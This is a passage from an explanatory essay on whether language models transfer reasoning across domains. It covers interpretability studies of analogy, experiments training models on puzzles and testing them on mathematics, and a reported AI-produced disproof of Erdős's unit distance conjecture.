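The number of relations also mattered. With 100, the model never learned to find counterparts. With 1,000, it learned to find them and then gradually lost the ability as training continued, while the energy rose again. The standard version of the task has 10,000 relations to choose from but only 90 ordered pairs per domain, so most of the relations used appear only once in each domain and almost identify the pair by themselves. Relations in ordinary text, such as "causes", recur constantly, so in this respect the standard version is easier than a natural analogy.

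Deeper models did poorly at first, but several recovered when trained with a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. These results therefore don't show that larger models are worse at analogy.

### The same signs in pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues then gave Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, a similar puzzle in a prompt. Entity 1 has relation *a* to entity 2 and relation *b* to entity 3. Entity 6 has relation *a* to entity 4 and relation *b* to entity 7. If 1 corresponds to 6, then 3 corresponds to 7. The 2-billion-parameter version assigned the right answer a probability of 74%.

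In the small transformer, alignment had developed during training. In Gemma 2, it developed from layer to layer as the model processed a single prompt, and the probability of the right answer rose as the energy fell. The researchers saw the same trend in Llama models, and in the larger Gemma 2 on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

The ability was sensitive to notation. When the researchers removed the brackets and letters that marked the entities, the probability of the right answer fell to 9%, and the model gave 6 a higher probability. The puzzle also supplies both domains and one matching pair, so it tests mapping but not retrieval.

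### Relations that are encoded but not applied

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied analogies between real facts, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept an item only if the model knew both facts when asked directly and could not get the answer without the first pair. This made it unlikely that errors came from missing knowledge or that correct answers came from simple association.

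To find out what a hidden state contained, researchers copied it into another prompt with examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", which led the model to put the relation into words. When the model had solved the analogy, the relation was often readable in the middle and upper layers, at the positions of "Jane Austen" and "*1984*". It was readable much less often when the model had failed, although the hidden states still contained information about the individual people and works.

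The researchers then tried to repair failed analogies by replacing the opening pair with one that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. If the model still failed, they copied the hidden state of the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

| Share of failures repaired | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
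| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, among the remaining failures | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| By either repair | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The first repair suggests that the model often failed to extract the relation from the original pair. The second suggests that the relation was sometimes present but did not reach where the model needed it. This second kind of failure is less typical of people, who can usually apply a relation easily once they have identified it.

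The patching rates are best cases, since they come from three relations (official language, author and composer) and from whichever combination of layers worked best. Patching in unrelated hidden states would help show how many repairs came merely from disturbing a wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues also tested stories, using instruction-tuned versions of the three model families. Each source story came with an analogous story and a distractor story that shared many of the source's nouns. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to distinguish the analogous pairs from the distractor pairs. The probe was right about 83% of the time in the middle layers of the Qwen model, but it could have done this partly by detecting shared nouns.

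A second measure, which is harder to explain that way, counts how often a word in one story and a word in the other are each other's closest match in the model's hidden states. When the model chose correctly, the source story matched the analogous story better than it matched the distractor, even though it shared more words with the distractor. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". This is the best evidence in these studies of a mapping between distant topics, though it is still a correlation.

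### Concept vectors and the limits of abstraction

If a model has an abstract idea of "opposite", it should use the same idea however the question is asked. Earlier researchers found function vectors, which combine the outputs of attention heads that help a model continue a pattern such as "hot, cold; big, small". Adding the vector for opposites to the model's activations when the prompt contains only "fast" can make it answer "slow".

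Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions. The researchers then looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format, and called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In all four models, the top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap.

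One test shows the difference. Llama 3.1 70B saw a mixture of English opposites and French translations, followed by "salty". By itself, it gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token gained most when the researchers added a vector for opposites, with the gain in percentage points:

| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
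| English questions | *sweet* (+56) | *sweet* (+49) |
| French questions | *su*, as in *sucré* (+31) | *sweet* (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | *sweet* (+35) |

The concept vector is more abstract, but it can only strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that without any examples in the prompt, function vectors made the 70B model produce a word's opposite 58% of the time, compared with 2% for concept vectors. A model can therefore represent a relation abstractly and still rely mostly on information tied to the prompt's format when it answers.

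The earlier paper found no concept vector for "next" or "previous". The 70B model was 98% accurate on familiar lists such as the days of the week, but it got almost no letter puzzles right once the alphabet was heavily shuffled. This is consistent with the model having learned particular sequences rather than a general relation. However, the search covered only representations that simple linear methods can detect, and newer models solve such puzzles.

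### Could an internal sign serve as a measurement?

Most of this evidence concerns short relations, such as "same as", "opposite of" and "author of". The entities in Minegishi and colleagues' task have no meaning, so its two domains are neither near nor distant. Lee and colleagues' stories come closer to far transfer, but the prompt supplies every candidate. None of these experiments traces how a model retrieves a method from a distant field and adapts it to a problem, and none examines the internals of the leading models of 2026.

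Models that apply a simple rule with similar accuracy can differ on an internal test. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on the ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, so a model could succeed by memorising which tokens belonged where. Li and Webb replaced the internal state for one role with the state for the other and counted how often the answer switched to match. This flip rate was 98% when every token could play either role and nearly zero when every token had a fixed role. Test accuracy was close to perfect throughout.

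A behavioural test could also expose the shortcut. When Li and Webb reversed the fixed roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models with a much larger vocabulary succeeded. An internal test would be most useful where evaluators cannot construct such a reversal.

Simply reading information out of a model is less reliable. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) used probes to find passages with parallel phrasing in Latin sermons. On a ranking scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.93 on a small Llama model that scored only 0.18 when prompted. A program that used only the distance between passages scored 0.98, so the probes' high score may reflect little more than position, rather than hidden ability in the model.

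Even patching can give misleading results, as Quirke (2026) shows in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Quirke tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic with clock times. In Qwen2.5, removing a set of heads damaged performance, and restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This moved the model towards the addition answer, but copying activity from another subtraction problem moved it slightly further. The head was evidently carrying general information about the prompt rather than the operation. A convincing test of transfer therefore needs a control that copies activity from a problem with the same operation, as well as evidence that the copied activity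 has the expected effect in a new prompt.

With such controls, a developer could use patching to check a suspected analogy, for example whether a model solving an ARCANA puzzle was using what it knows about pulleys. The developer would need matched prompts with and without the relation, and access to the model's internals. Finding an analogy that nobody suspects is much harder, because these patching tests all start from a relation the researchers have already chosen.

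## Training on puzzles and testing on mathematics

Researchers can't tell where an ability came from just by testing a finished model. They can partly solve this problem with open models by post-training a model in one domain and testing it in another. But they still don't control what the model learned in its initial training, or pretraining, so many of the results are hard to interpret.

Most of these experiments use a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Puzzles suit this method because a computer can generate them in large numbers and check any solution. Puzzles and hard mathematics problems look very different, but in both it helps to try an idea, check it and abandon it if it fails.

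### Four puzzles and no mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) post-trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four kinds of logic puzzle. In one of them, Bridges, the solver connects islands so that each has a stated number of bridges. The model had learned some mathematics in its earlier training, but the post-training included no mathematics problems.

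The starting model solved none of the puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers first fine-tuned it on correct puzzle solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. They then ran reinforcement learning twice, each time from the fine-tuned model, once with an ordinary reward and once with a bonus for unusual solutions. Testing after each stage showed how much that stage contributed.

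The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. AIME, an American competition, is easier. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.7 | 23.0 | 73.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 75.4 |
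| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 76.7 |

On the hard problems, pass@32 more than doubled. Fine-tuning added 7 points, ordinary reinforcement learning added 6, and the bonus added another 7. The final model still solved only 3% of these problems in a single attempt. On AIME, fine-tuning accounted for 39 of the 43 points gained, so most of that improvement came from imitating DeepSeek's solutions.

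### Depth and recovery

To find out what had changed, the researchers split each written solution into short passages and trained a small classifier to label them. It used nine labels, including planning, computing, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test) and backtracking (rejecting a line of work and returning to an earlier point). They also measured depth, the longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking. These are the averages per attempt on OlymMATH-Hard:

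| Stage | Hypotheses | Backtracks | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.17 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.63 |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.14 |

After fine-tuning on puzzles, the model began to make and abandon hypotheses in mathematics too. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the depth but removed most of the hypotheses and backtracks. Maniparambil and colleagues call this a trade-off between depth and recovery. They suggest that as the model got better at the puzzles, its first approach usually worked, so trying alternatives rarely increased its reward. The first approach often fails on hard mathematics, but by then the model had largely stopped trying others.

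One problem asks for the smallest value of the following expression, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive:

(2 + 5*y*)(3*x* + *z*)(*x* + 3*y*)(2*z* + 5) / (*xyz*)

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model found a lower limit for each bracket and combined the four limits to get 480. It found that the brackets could not all reach their limits at once, because three of them together require *z* = 3.6 and the fourth requires *z* = 2.5, but it still answered 480. The model trained with the bonus began with a worse approach, assuming that *x*, *y* and *z* are equal, which gives 784. It then checked whether this was a minimum, found that it wasn't, and started again with a method that gave the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

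The bonus works as follows:

1. Take a correct puzzle solution and measure how surprising each token is to a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the copy gave to that token.
2. Average the 100 most surprising tokens to get a score, *s*. An average over the whole solution would hardly vary, because most of its roughly 25,000 tokens are routine.
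3. Compare *s* with the scores of the other correct solutions to the same puzzle. If their mean is *μ* and their standard deviation is *σ*, then *z* = (*s* − *μ*)/*σ*, with *z* kept between −2 and 2.
4. Add 0.1 × *z* to the reward.

For example, if the mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a solution that scores 3.5 has *z* = 2 and gets a bonus of 0.2. Wrong solutions get no bonus, so the model can't increase its reward just by being unusual.

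The evidence that the bonus helped is weaker than the evidence that the training as a whole did. Of the 100 hard problems, 20 were solved by both versions, 16 by only the version with the bonus, and 9 by only the ordinary version. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, by a sign test. The researchers also reported each version's score from the point in training where it did best on this test, which tends to inflate both scores.

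Recovery explains only part of the difference. On those 16 problems, the version with the bonus succeeded in 24 of 512 attempts, or once or twice per problem. A hypothesis and a backtrack appeared close together in 3 of the 24 successes and 8 of the 488 failures. The pattern was therefore more common among the successes, but 21 of them lacked it. In another of the paper's examples, the recovery consisted of recalling the convention that the angle between two lines is the acute one. Maniparambil and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not prove what caused each success.

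Even if the model did learn the habit from the puzzles, this would be a different kind of transfer from the one tested with the fortress story. Gick and Holyoak's students reused the plan of a particular solution, whereas this model would have reused a general way of working, which Barnett and Ceci treat as a separate kind of learned skill.

### Results from other training domains

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains, in *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate reasoning tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic tasks, which involve following and designing procedures. Its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. The paper gives these gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, but they are percentage points. The relative gain was much larger in geometry because accuracy there started near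 zero. Training on games also raised algebra accuracy by 21.8 points, although the model soon stopped improving at the games.

*LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. Training on seven kinds of puzzle raised a model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 44.5% to 48.2%. Three of the tests account for all of this gain, and one of them, AIME, has only 30 problems. When the model was trained on just one kind of puzzle, its average rose most with nonograms, in which number clues reveal a picture on a grid. It fell slightly with zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues.

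Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, code and puzzles. They concluded that puzzles help with mathematics but not with coding, though their coding results are mixed. Training a base model on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie lowered its coding average from 67.5% to 56.1%. Adding a second set of puzzles raised the average to 71.4%. The same combination lowered the average of an instruction-tuned version from 72.9% to 71.3%.

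Results also conflict on whether training on code improves mathematics. It lowered the average mathematics score by 3.3 points in Li and colleagues' study, but in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained only on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics.

Two studies that covered more domains found a clearer pattern. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on 3,000 examples from each of six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Scores on logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and tabular tasks (answering questions about tables) barely changed unless the model trained on them directly. Within mathematics and code, scores rose much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

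*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and bold marks tests in the training domain. Rows from the same study are the safest to compare, because the tests differ between studies and the mathematics gain in the first row uses pass@32.

| Study | Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic and puzzles |
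|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Four puzzles | +20.0 | – | – | **+46.0 to +67.5** |
| Wong and colleagues | Seven puzzles | +3.7 | – | – | **Gain** |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithms | +29.1 algebra, +22.3 geometry | – | – | – |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algebra | +16.6 arithmetic | – | – | +0.8 games, −2.3 grid puzzles |
| Li and colleagues | Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | – | **+52.9** |
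| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | **+25.0** | −3.2 | – | +13.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Code | −3.3 | **+6.5** | – | +13.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | **+25.7** | – | +9.0 | +9.0 logic, +3.8 puzzles |
| Yang and colleagues | Science | +20.8 | – | **+27.3** | +3.6 logic, +2.3 puzzles |
| Yang and colleagues | Logic | +24.2 | – | +13.4 | **+76.6 logic**, +3.4 puzzles |
| Yang and colleagues | Puzzles | +18.2 | – | +18.5 | +12.8 logic, **+26.7 puzzles** |
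| Cheng and colleagues | Any other domain | Gain | Gain | Gain | Little change |

The order of training can also matter. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they reversed the order, the science score reached 40.8%.

### Activation of earlier skills

Yang and colleagues found that training on logic puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, and training on science questions raised it only slightly less. If the gains came from a structure that the training shared with mathematics, the choice of training domain should have mattered more. A simpler explanation is that the model had already learned much of the mathematics in pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning helped to activate it. Logic puzzles are presumably rarer in the pretraining data, so the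 model had less knowledge of them to activate. Both Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues favour this explanation.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, reports that a mathematics model from the Qwen family gained 21.4 points on a standard test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with accurate ones. Some of the gain may be due to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in its training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8% of the time. The gain also largely disappeared on a newer test.

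Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided that problem by testing on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained versions of OLMo 2, from the same family as Maniparambil and colleagues' model, with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, one version's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The questions and rewards contained no mathematics, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

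The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and a typical run probably gained much less. In a related experiment by the same team, the best of 16 runs gained 43.5 points and the average run gained 13.7. Versions of the model from early in pretraining hardly improved even with accurate rewards, later ones improved only with accurate rewards, and large gains from random rewards appeared only after the developers switched to more carefully selected training data.

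Training can also raise a score by changing how a model presents its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined models trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. Developers usually ask for the final answer in a marked box, and many scoring programs check there first. On 500 school science questions, training raised the score by 30.6 points when the scoring program read only the box, but by 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated elsewhere in the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each compared before and after training, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions came from changes in answer format.

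This figure does not apply directly to the puzzle experiments, because Lyu found that on mathematics problems with open answers the models nearly always used the box both before and after training, and format made almost no difference. But two of the studies in the table do show signs of a format effect. Li and colleagues trained a model on knights and knaves puzzles and found that it scored 73.2% on a mathematics test when the prompt had the same layout as in training, and 1.8% with the layout that Qwen models normally use. Yang and colleagues' model scored 8% to 11% before training on a science test where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the grading program could not find many of the model's answers, and some of the later gain probably came from the model learning to give answers the program could find.

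### Which controls separate the explanations

Maniparambil and colleagues accept part of the activation account. They expected the mathematical knowledge to come from earlier training and argue only that the puzzles improved how the model searched and checked. This leaves open whether the model learned to search and check from the puzzles or already could and started doing it more. Fine-tuning raised the number of labelled passages in a typical solution from 2.8 to 19.6, so it may have helped mainly by getting the model to write out more of its work.

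The most useful control would be to fine-tune a second copy on DeepSeek's solutions to problems that are not puzzles. *GameSmith* (2026), a study of training on games, describes such a control, which used the same stronger model's solutions to other reasoning problems, in the same format and with the same total amount of text. If both copies improve equally, the games or puzzles helped no more than the other problems did.

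| Control | What it separates | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Learning from correct answers or from any training at all | Mao and colleagues |
| Other material from the same stronger model | Learning from the source domain or from imitation | *GameSmith* |
| A second program to read the same answers | Better answers or better formatting | Lyu |
| Several training domains, same test | An effect of one domain or of any domain | Cheng, Li, Stojanovski, Wong, Yang and their colleagues |
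| Many attempts per problem | Solving new problems or solving the same ones more reliably | Cheng and colleagues; Maniparambil and colleagues |

Maniparambil and colleagues did not use the first two controls on their puzzles, but they did separate fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. They argue that the rise in pass@32 shows that the model can now solve problems it could not solve before, but 32 attempts may be too few to establish that. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than its starting model when both had few attempts, but the two were equal at 64 attempts and the starting model scored higher beyond that, so the starting model could already solve those problems, though less often.

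These controls can weaken the case for activation, but they don't directly test whether the model learns a structure. To test that, researchers could build two sets of puzzles that look alike and are equally hard, with only one set requiring the solver to backtrack. If the model learns a structure, training on the backtracking set should help more on mathematics problems with tempting dead ends, and the advantage should shrink on problems without them.

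### Evidence from larger models

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of 2026. Cheng and colleagues repeated their six-domain study at that size and found nearly the same pattern, except that performance on tabular tasks improved modestly with training on other domains. The larger model also scored higher than its starting model on AIME at every number of attempts they tried. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning adds more to a larger model, although this model was trained on all six domains, including mathematics.

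Format may matter less in 32-billion-parameter models than in smaller ones. Lyu tested one pair of models at this size and attributed only about 2% of the reported gain to format, with a plausible range from −19% to 20%. The starting model already put its answers in the box when asked. The developers used a different training method from the one used for the smaller models, so size may not explain the difference.

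Transfer from mathematics to puzzles remained poor. Cheng and colleagues gave zebra puzzles to two 32-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained on mathematics. Both scored about 1%, compared with 45% for Cheng and colleagues' own model, which was trained on similar puzzles. The scoring gave partial credit, so scores this close to zero may mean that many answers were in the wrong format.

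## The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

The training experiments used small models and problems with known answers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a much stronger, unreleased model had solved an open problem by disproving the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The disproof relies on algebraic number theory, the study of how numbers factorise in number systems larger than the whole numbers.

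The problem was open, so the model can't have copied the answer from its training data, which makes contamination much less of a worry than with a published puzzle. OpenAI was testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős problems. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, reports that the model produced the proof in a single attempt and that people then rewrote it more clearly with help from OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody pointed the model to number theory, so it had to find the source domain itself.

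### Equal distances on a grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. For five points, the maximum is seven. A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal steps also have length one. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, a point three places across and four places up is one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². The table shows the number of pairs one unit apart on a 16 by 16 grid for different spacings. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the counts for 1/5 and 1/√65, and the others can be worked out the same way.

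| Grid spacing | Steps of length one | Neighbours in an endless grid | Pairs among 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | 480 |
| 1/√5 | (1, 2) | 8 | 840 |
| 1/5 | (5, 0), (3, 4) | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | (1, 8), (4, 7) | 16 | 912 |
| 1/√1105 | (4, 33), (9, 32), (12, 31), (23, 24) | 32 | 0 |

Each step also counts with its numbers swapped or their signs changed. A finer grid can give a point more neighbours, but they are more grid spacings away. Many fall outside the grid, and at a spacing of 1/√1105 all of them do.

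Gaussian integers explain where the extra neighbours come from. These are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Each one marks the grid point *a* places across and *b* places up. Multiplying it by its mirror image, *a* − *bi*, gives *a*² + *b*², the square of the point's distance from zero.

Some ordinary primes split into mirror-image factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Since 65 = 5 × 13, taking one factor from each pair always gives a point at distance √65:

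- (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*
- (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*
- (2 − *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 8 + *i*
- (2 − *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 4 − 7*i*

Quarter turns of these four points give all 16 neighbours. The next prime that splits is 17, and including it doubles the number of neighbours to 32. It also multiplies the squared distance by 17, so the grid needs roughly 17 times as many points to fit the longer steps. The next doubling requires a factor of 29, and the one after that a factor of 37.

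Because each further gain in neighbours requires a larger increase in *n*, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős's grids have about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed *δ* above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below *n*^(1 + *δ*). The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to *n*^(4/3), far above the limit he conjectured. Most experts agreed with Erdős, partly because mathematicians had proved a similar limit for almost every other way of defining distance in the plane.

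### Fixed primes and a growing number field

The OpenAI model's proof still uses splitting primes, but in a different number system. A number field contains the fractions, solutions of some polynomial equation, such as *i* or √5, and every number that can be made from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to write down one of its numbers. The field behind Erdős's grid has degree 2, because its numbers have the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are fractions. Adding √5 raises the degree to 4.

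A prime can split further as the degree rises. In the Gaussian integers, 101 splits into one pair of factors, 10 + *i* and 10 − *i*. Adding √5 gives it two pairs, and adding √13, √17, √21 and √33 as well gives it 32. Choosing one factor from each pair then gives 2³², or about four billion, combinations from a single prime. Erdős's grid would need 32 different primes, each larger than the last, to give as many.

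Some of these combinations are unusable because the factors in larger fields are ideals, which multiply like numbers but may not correspond to actual numbers. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes, and dividing one by another in the same class always gives an actual number. The largest class therefore provides at least as many usable steps as the number of combinations divided by the number of classes.

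The construction next turns the field into points on a plane. Each number in the field still marks a point, but when the degree is above 2, the points for the field's version of the whole numbers crowd together everywhere. The construction therefore uses several versions of each number, such as the one with −√5 in place of √5, as coordinates in a space of many dimensions, where the numbers form a grid. It keeps the grid points inside a box and plots one coordinate of each. In the type of field the model used, a step of length one in the plotted coordinate also has length one in all the others, so such a step from any point at least one unit from the box's boundary stays inside the box.

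This changes how the number of neighbours grows with the number of points, *n*. Suppose, with invented figures, that each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours by 2. After *f* increases, there are *n* = 1,000^*f* points with about 2^*f* neighbours each. Since 2 is roughly 1,000^0.1, each point has about *n*^0.1 neighbours, however large *f* becomes. In Erdős's grid, the exponent keeps shrinking as *n* grows.

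The argument fails if the field's whole numbers become sparse too quickly as the degree rises. The proof therefore requires infinitely many fields that avoid this problem and in which the model's chosen primes still split completely. The model obtained them from class field towers, which are sequences of fields in which each field contains the one before.

Golod–Shafarevich theory provides a test for whether a tower goes on forever. Mathematicians describe the tower's symmetries by generators and relations, which are the rules that the generators obey. If the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators, the tower never ends. In an example from the companion paper, the tower has five generators and at most six relations, one of which forces 101 to split. Six is just below 5²/4 = 6.25, so this tower never ends.

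That example is a human simplification. The model's own proof needed several splitting primes and a slightly different kind of tower, and Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, noticed after reading it that one prime was enough. The two constructions compare like this:

| Part | Erdős's grid | New construction |
|---|---|---|
| Number field | Fixed, degree 2 | Degree keeps growing |
| Ordinary primes | More and larger ones | A fixed set |
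| Region that holds the points | Keeps growing | Fixed size in each coordinate |
| Source of equal distances | Many primes, one pair of factors each | Few primes, many pairs of factors each |
| Points in the plane | The grid itself | A projection from a higher dimension |

The model proved that some fixed gain in the exponent exists but did not calculate it. The companion paper's version has a gain of about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. If we ignore constant factors, *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before this gain doubled the number of pairs. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened each step and raised the gain to 0.014, which is enough to double the number of pairs at about 2 × 10²¹ points.

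The gain is tiny, but it disproves the conjecture because it never shrinks to zero as the number of points grows. It has no benefit for small sets of points. Understanding AI describes a pattern of 1,345 points, built in a similar way, that has 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

### Was this far transfer?

Geometry and algebraic number theory are different specialities, and the experts were surprised that class field towers were relevant to distances in the plane. Daniel Litt, who co-wrote the companion paper, suggests that a problem like this may stay open because its solution needs ideas that most people working on it don't know.

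Erdős had already connected the two subjects, however. Sawin points out that Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the new construction, and anyone who thinks of the grid's points as Gaussian integers has a reason to wonder about other number fields. Number theorists had also used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres in high dimensions. Even the trick of sorting combinations into classes resembles an earlier argument about a different problem. The model's achievement was to combine these ideas and apply them to a problem about the plane.

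Sawin explains why people who tried other number fields would probably have given up. The natural approach is to pick one new field and let the region of points grow, as Erdős did. But in any fixed field, the supply of large primes follows essentially the same law, so the calculation gives Erdős's bound again. A field of higher degree can have many more small primes, but their contribution becomes negligible as the region grows. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a more complicated field to help, or to try an endless sequence of them. The advantage of higher-degree fields appears only when the region stays fixed and the degree grows.

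Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. He also had many choices to make, such as how large the primes and the region should be. So besides retrieving the idea, he would have had to believe it was worth pursuing through a long stretch without encouragement.

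Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, gives four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet:

1. Spend significant time on the unit distance problem.
2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it.
3. Believe that it was worth extending the grid to other number fields, and spend significant time exploring them.
4. Know class field theory well enough to see that existing results could supply the right fields.

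Spending time on the problem and doubting Erdős's conjecture have little to do with analogy, and a model that can work for hours on an idea that will probably fail has an advantage at both. The part most like the fortress experiments is knowing class field theory and recognising that it applied. Bloom was less surprised after learning that the result was a counterexample, and even less surprised when he saw how closely it extended the original grid.

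The subjects connected in the disproof are both mathematical, and Erdős had already linked them, so they are closer than warfare and medicine. But a language model has probably read the fortress story alongside the radiation problem many times, and it could not have read this solution. The disproof is therefore better evidence that a model can make a connection absent from its training data.

### How many hints would an expert need?

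Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, offers a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, based on the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The 2^*k* term is the number of possible hint sequences of that length, which an expert without the hints might have to try. A 3-bit hint adds 8 to the total, and a 20-bit hint adds about a million.

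Common advice should take few bits to encode. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, because the only alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers would count it as more than one bit here, since few experts seriously doubted the conjecture. For example, if an expert thought the conjecture had a 1 in 16 chance of being false, the hint would count as four bits by the usual measure of surprise.

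Gowers thinks one more generic hint would get an expert as far as replacing the Gaussian integers with a larger system. For the next stage, Sawin suggested a more specific hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors bounded in size. That hint might not be enough to finish the proof. Gowers still guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled Erdős's related problem about distinct distances.

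He calls this wild speculation, and it has a weakness that he partly acknowledges. Ideas from a distant field can take very few words to state but decades to find, so the measure has to add extra difficulty for surprising ideas. Experts who have seen the answer will probably add too little. Gick and Holyoak's students also needed only a one-sentence hint, yet few of them thought to use the fortress story without it.

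Understanding AI reports that soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with one small hint. GPT-5.5 evidently had the knowledge and skill for most of the proof. The unreleased model's advantage was at least partly that it found the direction on its own.

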